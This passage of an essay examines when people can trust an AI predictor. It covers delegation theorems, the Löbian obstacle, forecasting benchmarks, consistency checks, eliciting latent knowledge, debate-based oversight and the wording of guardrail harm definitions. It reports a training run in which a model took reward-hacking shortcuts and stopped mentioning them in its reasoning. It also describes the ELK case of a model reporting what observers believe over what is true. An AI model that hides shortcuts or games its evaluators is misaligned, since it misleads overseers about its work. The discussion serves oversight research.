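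Hearing the predictor's probability can be more useful than letting the predictor decide. Suppose that adopting the drug breaks even at an 85% chance of success. A group that acted on the predictor's 80% as its own judgment would then reject a drug that works. A group that hears "80%" and knows what it means can infer that the drug works and adopt it. Herrmann and colleagues make a similar point with an underconfident forecaster who says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. Their principal also starts from an even chance. Whatever the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, the principal does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide whether to buy it as by deciding without the forecast. But a principal who had heard "60%" would want to buy the ticket at 0.90, and the forecaster would refuse it.

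Total trust implies that using the predictor's probabilities is better than using one's old ones, but not that a person should stop thinking once they hear the forecast. A group that knows the predictor's tendencies can often do better by treating the forecast as evidence than by adopting it outright, as long as the forecast does not itself change the outcome.

### When the delegate has other values

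So far the person and the expert have wanted the same things. Herrmann and colleagues' own theorem drops that assumption and lets the delegate have its own probabilities and values, both of which the principal may be unsure of. The principal prefers delegation in every decision if and only if the delegate strictly prefers one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning the delegate's beliefs and values. This must hold for every pair of acts and every combination of beliefs and values the delegate might have. The condition implies that whenever the delegate finds one event more likely than another, the principal, having learned the delegate's beliefs and values, must find it at least as likely as the other.

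The proof shows how a single disagreement can lead the delegate to a wrong decision. If the principal would prefer a in some situation and the delegate would choose b, we can construct two acts that have the same results as each other outside that situation. Inside it, one works like a and the other like b. Only the disagreement then matters to the choice between them, so the delegate picks the wrong one. The proof needs a set of acts rich enough to contain such combinations. It also assumes that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values, so unlike the earlier theorem, it does not cover modest experts.

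This is a very demanding standard. An adviser who shares all the hospital's probabilities but minds the patients' nausea half as much as the patients do would fail it, because that difference would change the choice between some pair of treatments. People still hire such advisers, and Herrmann and colleagues think they are often right to. For a limited range of decisions, the delegate's greater accuracy or the decisions and options open to it may outweigh the difference in values.

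Two of their small examples show the balance. In the first, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If her agent, Bob, decides for her, he first looks into a different box and learns one number that Alice's box does not contain. But he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Her average payoff over the twelve equally likely cases is then 23/12, or about 1.92, so she does slightly better alone. In the second example, Bob shares her values and beliefs but can reach two extra boxes that never lose money. Delegating raises her average payoff from 0.67 to 1.90, so she could pay Bob up to 1.23 without being worse off. Access to more options can also do harm if some of them are much worse.

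### Does a predictor without values escape?

Herrmann and colleagues do not discuss a predictor that has no values, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. In the case where Alice loses by delegating, she would have averaged 14/6, or about 2.33, if Bob had shared her values, because he would have used his information as she would. If Bob only reports what he saw and Alice decides, she also averages 2.33 whatever Bob wants, as long as his report is honest. The information raises her average by 0.33, but letting Bob decide lowers it by more than that.

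A predictor that returns only probabilities is like the Bob who reports. The person supplies the values, so the part of the theorem about differing values does not apply. This is probably the best decision-theoretic argument for separating prediction from choice. The person still needs good reason to trust the probabilities, which is the demanding condition Dorst and colleagues describe.

The escape becomes doubtful once people ask for plans. Someone has to turn "Which treatment plan should the hospital adopt?" into statements that are true or false. The hospital could write down a payoff for every outcome and have the scaffold choose the plan with the highest expected payoff. The scaffold and predictor together would then behave like a delegate whose beliefs are the predictor's probabilities and whose values are the written payoffs, so the theorem applies to them. To delegate every decision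 to this system, the hospital would need the payoffs to rank plans as it would on reflection. If the payoffs leave out nausea, the system will choose plans as the adviser who doesn't mind nausea would.

The hospital might instead ask how likely its board is to approve of each plan a year from now. That question has a true answer, but choosing the plan with the highest probability substitutes the probability of approval for the board's interests. Even with accurate figures from an honest predictor, the hospital would choose a plan with a 99% chance of approval and a small benefit over one with a 90% chance and a very large benefit.

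The escape therefore seems to hold while people see the probable outcomes of each plan and compare the plans themselves. It weakens as they delegate the comparison, and disappears when the scaffold's score determines the choice. Even people who compare the plans themselves usually work from a list produced by a search procedure. That search adds reach, which the predictor's accuracy does not, and so brings the possible benefits and dangers that Herrmann and colleagues describe. A scaffold that only blocks plans above a fixed risk limit is not choosing the highest expected payoff, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

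### Limited trust at high stakes

Herrmann and colleagues say that total trust is rare in practice. Most people would trust a predictor only on some subjects, as they trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about their careers. Dorst and colleagues define this local trust by restricting total trust to quantities whose values depend only on the subject in question. They conjecture that people have local trust in a predictor exactly when they prefer to delegate decisions about that subject to it. They have proved that the preference implies local trust, but not that local trust implies the preference.

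Limiting the subject does not limit the stakes. Suppose that a plan pays 1 if it is safe and loses 50 if it is not, while doing nothing pays 0. (The numbers are invented.) With a probability p of safety, the plan's expected payoff is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 50 = 51p − 50,

so it breaks even at p = 50/51, or about 98.04%. If the predictor reports 99%, the expected payoff by its figures is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, and the plan looks worthwhile. But if such plans turn out safe only 95% of the time when the predictor reports 99%, the plan is really worth 0.95 − 2.50 = −1.55.

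The theorem uses this kind of failure. Here X is the plan's payoff, and doing nothing corresponds to the sure payment. The predictor's expectation of X is at least 0.49, but a person who knew the predictor's record would expect −1.55. Many people would call a predictor excellent if 95% of the plans it described as safe were safe, and for many decisions the error would make no difference, as the table shows.

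| Loss if the plan is unsafe | Break-even chance of safety | Expected payoff at the reported 99% | Expected payoff at the true 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | +0.94 | +0.70 |
| 19 | 95.0% | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 98.04% | +0.49 | −1.55 |
| 90 | 98.90% | +0.09 | −3.55 |

The report leads to a bad decision only if the possible loss is between 19 and 99 times the gain. Below 19, the plan is worth adopting even at the true rate. Above 99, it isn't worth adopting even at the reported rate, but a report of 99.9% could then mislead in the same way. So a person may have good reason to follow the predictor on hundreds of small decisions but none to follow it on a large one, even if the subject and the predictor's accuracy are the same.

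If events that a predictor rates at 99% happen only 95% of the time, a person who knows this can correct for it and refuse a plan that would be acceptable at 99% but not at 95%. That person is using the forecast as evidence and doesn't need to trust the predictor completely. But it is difficult to learn the true rate, because distinguishing 95% from 99% takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate. They simulated principals who repeatedly chose whether to delegate, using a standard rule for balancing new trials against past results. The principals reliably settled on the right policy when payoffs varied little. This method is poorly suited to the plan that loses 50, because the plan's payoff has a standard deviation of about 11, much larger than its average loss, and the principal loses 50 with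 each informative failure. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

### Trusting reasoning that one cannot follow

Total trust seems to solve the problem of Vingean reflection. The hospital group only has to be willing, for each answer it might hear from the predictor, to move its own judgment at least as far as that answer requires. It can do this without foreseeing which answer the predictor will give.

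The solution is incomplete because the theory keeps the Bayesian assumption of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person could learn nothing from a predictor that had only thought for longer about the same data. Total trust is therefore a good model of deferring to a predictor with more data, but a poorer model of deferring to one that draws conclusions people could not reach from data they already have.

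Researchers have also approached the problem through logic, using agents that act on proofs. This is where the two failures that MIRI describes come from. In the setting of LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent and its successors share the same axioms, and an agent trusts a successor if it can prove that whatever the successor concludes is true. The Löbian obstacle arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal.
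2. It considers building a successor that also acts on proofs in T. It cannot list in advance the proofs that the successor will find.
3. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove a general guarantee in T: for every statement P, if T proves P, then P is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when T can prove P itself.
5. The guarantee covers false statements too, such as 2 + 2 = 5. If T proved the guarantee, it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and so it would be inconsistent.

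Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write Löb's theorem as □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". The proof uses a sentence S that the theory T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, T proves both "if S is provable, then P" and that S is provable, so it proves P. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that if S is provable, P is provable. If T also proves that P is true whenever it is provable, then it proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S and, by the first argument, P.

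An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker formal system than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Demski and Garrabrant add that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

The procrastination paradox illustrates the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts without grounds. The agent wants someone to press a button eventually and does not mind when. Each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's self, which reasons the same way.

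1. Today's self will leave the button alone if it can conclude that a later self will press it.
2. It assumes, without further reason, that whatever tomorrow's self concludes is true.
3. Tomorrow's self will either press the button or leave it alone, having concluded that a later self will press it.
4. Today's self concludes that someone presses the button either way, and leaves it alone.
5. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

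The agent's belief is false but consistent, because on any given day the button could still be pressed later. The paradox arises only if the days never end and delay has no penalty, so a deadline or a preference for pressing sooner would prevent it.

The Löbian obstacle has no close counterpart for a person who relies on a predictor. The hospital group trusts the predictor to a degree, based on outside evidence such as the accuracy of its past forecasts and how the developers trained it, and does not require a proof that every answer is true. The group would learn little by asking the predictor whether its answers are reliable, because an unreliable predictor might also say yes, but this is ordinary circularity rather than the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem would matter again if developers demanded a formal proof that all of a successor's conclusions were true.

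The procrastination paradox has a counterpart here, though only by analogy. Managers might adopt the predictor before anyone has compared its 99% reports with what happened, because they expect an audit next year. Next year's managers see that the hospital has managed well enough without an audit, and they postpone it until the new version arrives. Each decision seems reasonable if someone later does the audit. A hospital has a finite number of years, but a plan that can lose 50 may fail long before the last of them.

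Several institutions can produce the same result by deferring to one another. A hospital relies on the predictor because the regulator has not objected, and the regulator does not object because well-run hospitals rely on it. As with the button, the remedy is for someone to act without waiting for the others. A named person has to check the high-stakes answers by a fixed date, using evidence that does not come from the predictor.

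## How can people check a predictor that knows more than they do?

The person who must check the hospital's high-stakes answers cannot redo the predictor's reasoning. They can compare past forecasts with outcomes, look for contradictions between answers, read the predictor's explanations, and ask other people or AI systems to criticise those explanations. Only the comparison with outcomes tests the answers against what happened, and it is the slowest check.

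### How long a record must be

The plan that gains 1 if it is safe and loses 50 if it is not breaks even at a 98.04% chance of safety. Suppose the checker collects past plans that the predictor rated 99% safe and finds that all n of them turned out safe. If such plans were really safe only 98.04% of the time, the chance of so clean a record would be (50/51)ⁿ, and at any worse rate it would be smaller. The record excludes these rates at the 95% level once that chance drops to 5%:

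(50/51)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(50/51) ≈ 151.3.

The checker therefore needs 152 resolved cases without a failure. One failure raises the number to 241. A hospital that made ten such decisions a year would need about 15 years to reach 152, and a new version of the predictor would put much of that record in doubt.

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would usually fail the test. If plans rated 99% safe are safe 99% of the time, the chance of 152 safe plans in a row is only 22%. The table repeats the calculation for the other losses considered earlier.

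| Loss if the plan is unsafe | Break-even chance of safety | Cases needed without a failure | Chance of passing at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 17 | 84% |
| 19 | 95.0% | 59 | 55% |
| 50 | 98.04% | 152 | 22% |
| 90 | 98.90% | 272 | 6% |

The number of clean cases needed is roughly three times the ratio of the possible loss to the gain. A plan whose possible loss is a million times its gain would need about 3 million clean cases, more than any institution will ever have.

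These figures are valid only if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If all 152 plans relied on the same few studies, their success would be much weaker evidence, because one flaw in those studies could make the next plan fail too. The figures also leave out any other evidence the checker has. Someone with good reason to trust the predictor's training could accept a shorter record, but it is hard to say how much shorter.

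Backtesting is a quicker way to build a track record. The checker asks about past events and gives the predictor only information from before they happened. This suits a predictor with a fixed dataset, since its developers know when the data end. However, later information can leak in. For this reason, analysts at the forecasting platform Metaculus wrote in *AI forecasting in 2026* that they do not regard backtests as conclusive evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters.

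### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The available records come from ordinary language models with search tools, not from a predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues propose. These records give a rough idea of what the technology can do.

One of the newest checks is a backtest, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), which gave eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a given figure. The models could search a news archive and web pages that a separate reviewer had screened for later information. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 58.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. Even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of answering 50% every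 time. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than that constant answer, with or without search.

Leakage probably explains little of this result. The archive contained only pages captured before July, and searching it alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from search.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate but differed in measured calibration. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The average gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. With only 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all ten bands equally would show a gap of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with errors of several percentage points in any one band.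 The hospital's decision depends on whether events forecast at 99% happen 99% or 98% of the time, and a test of this size cannot detect that difference.

Forecasting bots have quickly narrowed the gap with professional forecasters. In a Metaculus tournament on events in early 2026, a team of the best bots faced ten professionals on 99 questions and scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals kept a clearer lead as individuals, and nine of the ten finished above every bot.

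ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

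Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 had done worse. A system could therefore score well by copying the price. Wang and colleagues hid market prices from their models, and six of the eight still came within 3 points of the market on the 54 questions that had a market price.

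A system that matches the market has roughly reached people's collective judgment. But the hospital needs to know whether to follow the predictor when it departs from that judgment, and a record of agreement contains few such cases. The backtest also suggests that several AI systems may do little to catch one another's errors. When published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening weekend, searching led the models to the same wrong consensus, and they treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes.

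### Questions that a record does not reach

Most forecasting benchmarks score forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI models. But the point holds for any young benchmark, because distant questions have not had time to resolve.

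A predictor could also build an excellent record on short-term questions by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. A record built on that rule would not show whether the predictor could recognise a change such as the start of an epidemic.

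The same tournament shows that accuracy can vary by subject. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical scores overall, but on four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Someone who trusted their AI forecasts because of their overall record would have been misled.

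The institute also looked for a link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. In this group, choosing the forecasters with the best short-term records would therefore not have favoured either the more worried or the less worried view. This does not prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which long-term beliefs are right.

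If the guardrail blocks a plan because the predicted risk is too high, nobody finds out whether the plan would have caused harm. The record of outcomes then covers only plans with low enough predicted risk, so people can use it to find missed dangers but not false alarms. A hospital could find false alarms by carrying out a random sample of blocked plans, but only where the possible harm is small enough to make that acceptable. A forecast of a one-in-10,000 risk is also hard to check, because a single outcome gives almost no evidence about whether the right figure was one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

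### Contradictions between answers

A checker can find some errors without knowing any outcomes. If the predictor gives the lung drug a 46% chance of success and, asked separately, a 60% chance of failure, the two figures add up to 106%, so they cannot both be right. This works equally well for events 30 years away. For example, the probability of a harm event by 2056 must be at least as high as its probability by 2046.

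*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this kind of test for systems whose answers people cannot judge directly. In its forecasting experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered questions about events and their opposites, paraphrases of the same question, and questions whose probabilities should obey Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) generalized the method. Each check specifies a logical relation between questions and the condition that the forecasts must meet as a result, and a score measures how far they are from meeting it.

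A more recent experiment puts all the relations between a set of answers into one measure. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treated a model's probabilities as betting prices and calculated the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. A result due to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti says that no such profit exists exactly when the probabilities fit together. In one case, a model gave these probabilities for the next day's return on a share, measured in standard deviations:

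- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The two narrower ranges make up the wider one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who buys a third of a bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a bet on the wide one gains

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the share does, because the payouts cancel. This profit is also a minimum for the model's error. To make the three figures fit together, someone would have to move at least one of them by at least 1.1 percentage points. The posterior never contradicts itself, so in the Scientist AI the same calculation would show that at least one answer was at least that far from the posterior.

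Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of a share and a date, asking each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In the worst model, at least one answer in each set was off by about 20 points on average. Irrelevant details in the question could raise the profit tenfold. Adding questions that linked two shares also raised it, a concern for hospital plans that involve many connected events.

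More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly consistent but absurd. Similarly, if researchers hid the same side effect in every study, a posterior based on those studies would still pass every consistency check.

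The correlation between consistency and accuracy may be weaker for the Scientist AI. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent. Because consistency was a by-product of accuracy in that work, it was a useful sign of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues train their predictor directly to remove inconsistencies, so passing a consistency test would mainly show that this part of the training had worked, though failing one would still be informative.

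A checker cannot tell from a contradiction alone which forecast is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that adjusting forecasts until they agree can make a good one worse while repairing a bad one. It proposes looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast, but this check is only as good as the explanations the system provides.

### What is true and what a person would believe

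An explanation helps only if it reflects what produced the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but may not include in its answers.

In the main example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the vault may represent the theft, while the people still see a diamond. To find out what the AI has represented, its developers train it to answer questions, using cases where they know the answer.

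Two different ways of answering fit that training. The system could translate its internal model into words and report what is true, or it could work out what a person looking at the camera would believe and report that. Whenever the people are right, both methods give the same answer, so the training does not favor either one. They differ only after the theft, when people most need the truth. If the developers made mistakes in some training cases, reporting what people believe would fit the training better than reporting the truth.

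The hospital group could face the same problem with the lung drug. Suppose a strange pattern in the dosing records leads the predictor's internal model to represent a side effect that no expert has noticed. If the predictor reported what an expert would believe, it would give a reassuring answer and cite all the published studies in its explanation. Its record on earlier drugs might be excellent, because the experts were right about those drugs.

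Bengio and colleagues respond by distinguishing facts from communication acts. Because training also treats the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of the record, the predictor is regularly trained to assess statements of fact, even in fields with few direct measurements. A user can then ask whether the drug is safe and, as a separate question with a separate answer, what an expert would say about its safety.

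The other part of their response concerns explanations. If the predictor gave the lung drug an 80% chance when asked directly, but its probabilities for the Explainer's intermediate statements still implied 46%, the training objective would penalise the mismatch. Training should therefore penalise the predictor for a rationale that sounds good but does not support its conclusion.

In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gives a simpler account of what this can guarantee. He asks the audience to think of the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown, and argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers. It might still answer "unknown" about something it has represented internally, because training may only have taught it to report what people could have worked out. He covers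 uncertain events by turning them into statements about probability. For example, "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, even though the harm itself is uncertain.

This guarantee would be enough for a guardrail that treats "unknown" as a reason to stop, at least where stopping is safe. Bengio told the audience that it was "not a complete solution". When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he said that the meanings of the hidden statements might drift during training. He suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's meanings for the same words. That could catch a large change in meaning, but an ordinary model learned from what people write, so it is a poor test of whether "the drug is safe" means that the drug is safe or only that people would say so.

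The 2026 paper also concedes that the problem "is not fully resolved". A network may contain representations that no sentence expresses, and the Explainer cannot reveal these. The remaining danger it describes is a hidden process in the network that produces mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which their safety argument treats as very rare. On that view, the guarantee does not need a complete solution, so the safety argument depends less on the explanations. But this also means that a checker cannot use them to confirm the argument's premises.

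The most promising part of the proposal is its use of direct measurements, proofs and program outputs, which do not depend on anyone's opinion and so help separate "true" from "widely believed". They may not be enough, because a predictor that reported what careful scientists would eventually verify would fit the same data but miss whatever those scientists could never discover. Bengio's guarantee for confident answers also applies only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. Someone would have to test how often any real predictor's confident answers are right, which again takes hundreds of resolved cases.

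### Explanations that training has shaped

Training can accidentally make a model's explanations less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as exploiting a flaw in the test. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

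Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs.

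A reader who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The problem extends beyond shortcuts, because any training that rewards explanations for how they look can change the explanations without changing what they are supposed to explain. If users rated forecasts with reassuring reasons more highly, and developers trained on those ratings, the reasons would become more reassuring whether or not the forecasts improved. The same could happen more slowly if developers repeatedly chose the version whose explanations they liked best.

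The Scientist AI might escape this for two reasons. First, consequence-invariant training rewards only agreement with the posterior, while Google's model earned rewards for completing tasks and so could gain from a shortcut. Second, Bengio and colleagues would penalise an explanation for failing to fit the data and the predictor's other probabilities, rather than for what it reveals, as the Google penalty did. Leaving out an awkward statement would help only if the remaining statements predicted the data just as well.

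This argument rests on the design, and no published experiment has tested it. The training objective still favours coherent explanations, and a coherent explanation can leave out what matters. A useful test would be to plant a known but unpopular cause in the training data and see whether the Explainer proposes it. Developers would have to keep the result out of training, or they would be rewarding explanations for passing the test.

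### Weaker judges of stronger systems

People can also have one AI system criticise another and judge the dispute themselves. This helps if people find flaws in an argument more easily when an opponent points them out. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges who could not read a story chose between two answers to a question about it. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text, and a tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine.

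Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, perhaps because it is easier to argue well for the truth than against it.

The judges in the experiment were at a disadvantage mostly because they had less information. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, and the verified quotations gave them parts of it they could trust. A predictor may instead be ahead because it draws conclusions that people could not follow even with all the data. Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing that case in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again did better than letting the judge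 answer alone when the judge lacked access to a text, but the results were mixed when the judge and the debaters had the same information.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges did better with debate on every type of task. A hospital that reads only the predictor's own explanation is closer to the single-adviser setup, although an honest predictor would not argue for an assigned side. The scaffold could instead have a separate system make the best case against each high-stakes forecast, and require both sides to cite measurements that the checker can look up.

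Judges who are right 88% of the time could not settle whether a plan meets a required 98.04% chance of safety. They could still help the hospital decide which forecasts to investigate further, for example by repeating a measurement or running a small trial before enrolling more patients.

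## Who says what counts as good or harmful?

A forecast can be accurate and still miss what matters to people. The hospital group's 46% is the chance that the lung drug meets its trial's primary endpoint, the result that the trial's designers chose in advance as the mark of success. If they chose a score on a breathing test, the forecast leaves out whether patients can climb their own stairs again, and checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the omission. The predictor has no values, so people have to supply them, and they do so in several places, some of which look like technical settings.

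### Where values enter

People's judgments about what counts as good or harmful enter most obviously through the questions they ask the predictor. If a hospital asks only about survival and cost, it will have no figures for other outcomes to weigh against them.

People also define the harm event, H, for the guardrail. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond some threshold, so someone has to decide how much political influence, for example, is too much.

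The designers then decide how much risk to accept, for each answer and for the deployment as a whole. Bengio and colleagues call the overall limit a normative choice, and they treat it as given in their theorem.

Finally, someone decides what happens when the system gives no answer. Silence may be the worst possible reply from a mental-health chatbot to a person in crisis, even though the guardrail uses it as the cautious option. The operator needs a fallback, such as a crisis line number or a handover to a nurse. The nurse costs more, so in choosing a fallback the operator also decides how much to spend on the people its system declines to answer.

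### Does H have to be right?

Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H, and they do not assess whether designers have chosen well. They add that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". Optimization here means searching hard for outcomes that satisfy the definition's wording, whether or not they match what its author intended.

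They reply that H doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. This is reasonable, since the predictor doesn't have the goal of avoiding H. An agent with that goal would have a reason to look for outcomes that avoid H only as written, so any gap in the definition could be disastrous. They also point out that designers can write H in ordinary language. The posterior can then spread its probability over several readings, and a danger under any plausible reading raises the estimated risk.

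H also slightly affects the predictor itself, because the same paper requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about H. This doesn't change the correct answers, but it influences which questions the predictor learns to answer accurately, so the predictor may be worse at estimating a harm that nobody wrote into H. Gaps in H also matter if a person or program searches through many plans for one that passes the guardrail.

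### One harm event, written out

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument includes a mental-health chatbot, for which they take H to be severe mental-health harm to some number of "initially healthy users". Suppose the designers turn this into a statement that is true or false: "At least 100 users who were healthy when they began using the chatbot develop a severe, diagnosed mental illness within a year." Almost every phrase in this sensible-sounding statement excludes some people who could be harmed.

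| Words in the definition | A case they miss |
|---|---|
| "at least 100" | Ninety-nine users fall severely ill. |
| "users" | A user with new delusions attacks a relative who has never used the chatbot. |
| "healthy when they began" | The chatbot agrees with a depressed user that their family would be better off without them. |
| "severe" | Thousands of users give up their friends for the chatbot and are mildly unhappy for years. |
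| "diagnosed" | A user falls ill but never sees a doctor. |
| "within a year" | Slow damage becomes visible in the third year. |

Omitting people who are already ill is particularly awkward because the paper's introduction warns that flattering chatbots can harm psychologically vulnerable users by endorsing their dangerous beliefs or plans.

The wording also counts some good outcomes as harm. Suppose a user has an undetected illness and everyone assumes at the start that they are healthy. A reply that persuades them to see a doctor makes a diagnosis more likely, so the guardrail could withhold the advice they need.

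Scale is another problem. If a million healthy people use the chatbot and one in a thousand would have become severely ill anyway, about 1,000 diagnoses will follow whatever the chatbot does, so H is practically certain from the start. The guardrail measures increases in log-odds, and Bengio and colleagues cap probabilities slightly below 1 to keep these finite. With both probabilities at the cap, the measured increase would be zero even if the chatbot doubled the number of people who fell ill. The designers could add "because of the chatbot" to H, but the predictor would then have to estimate what caused each illness, which even psychiatrists may dispute.

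Weighing several readings helps with some of this. Take the word "severe", and suppose the posterior gives a 70% probability to a narrow reading and 30% to a wider one that includes losing all one's friends. A certain reply leaves the risk under the narrow reading at 1% but raises it from 1% to 21% under the wider one. The overall risk then rises from 1% to

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 21% = 7%,

which multiplies the odds of H by about 7.5. A guardrail would probably react to that. If the wider reading had a probability of only 1%, the overall risk would rise to just 1.2%.

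The phrase "healthy when they began" has no such uncertainty, because it plainly excludes people who were already ill, and an honest predictor should read it that way. So the reply works for vague wording but not for wording that is clear and mistaken. A designer who tries hard to be precise may get less protection than one who writes "serious harm to anyone's mental health" and lets the posterior cover the possible meanings.

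The argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to harms that require the guardrail to make many mistakes or very large ones. But a single ordinary misjudgment about one person in crisis could bring about the broader H. The safety theorem therefore gives the least support to the definition that protects the most people. Designers could use a narrow H for the theorem and a broad one for everyday use, but they should not cite the theorem in support of the broad one.

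### Asking the predictor what is good

The hospital might try to avoid these choices by asking the predictor what would be good. But that could mean at least three things.

"Good" and "harmful" could mean what people say they value or object to. A survey could settle whether most of the trial's patients would tell an interviewer that they would accept daily nausea for six more months of life. The predictor can handle this like any other question about the world.

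"Good" could also mean what people would endorse after reflection. A patient who says in a survey that they wouldn't accept a drug's nausea might accept it after a week of talking to others who have taken the drug. This is still a question about what people would say, but usually in a situation that never happens.

"Good" could also mean what is right, whatever anyone thinks. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences, since some people are sadists. Even a perfect survey of human preferences would include those of sadists, so its results could differ from what is right.

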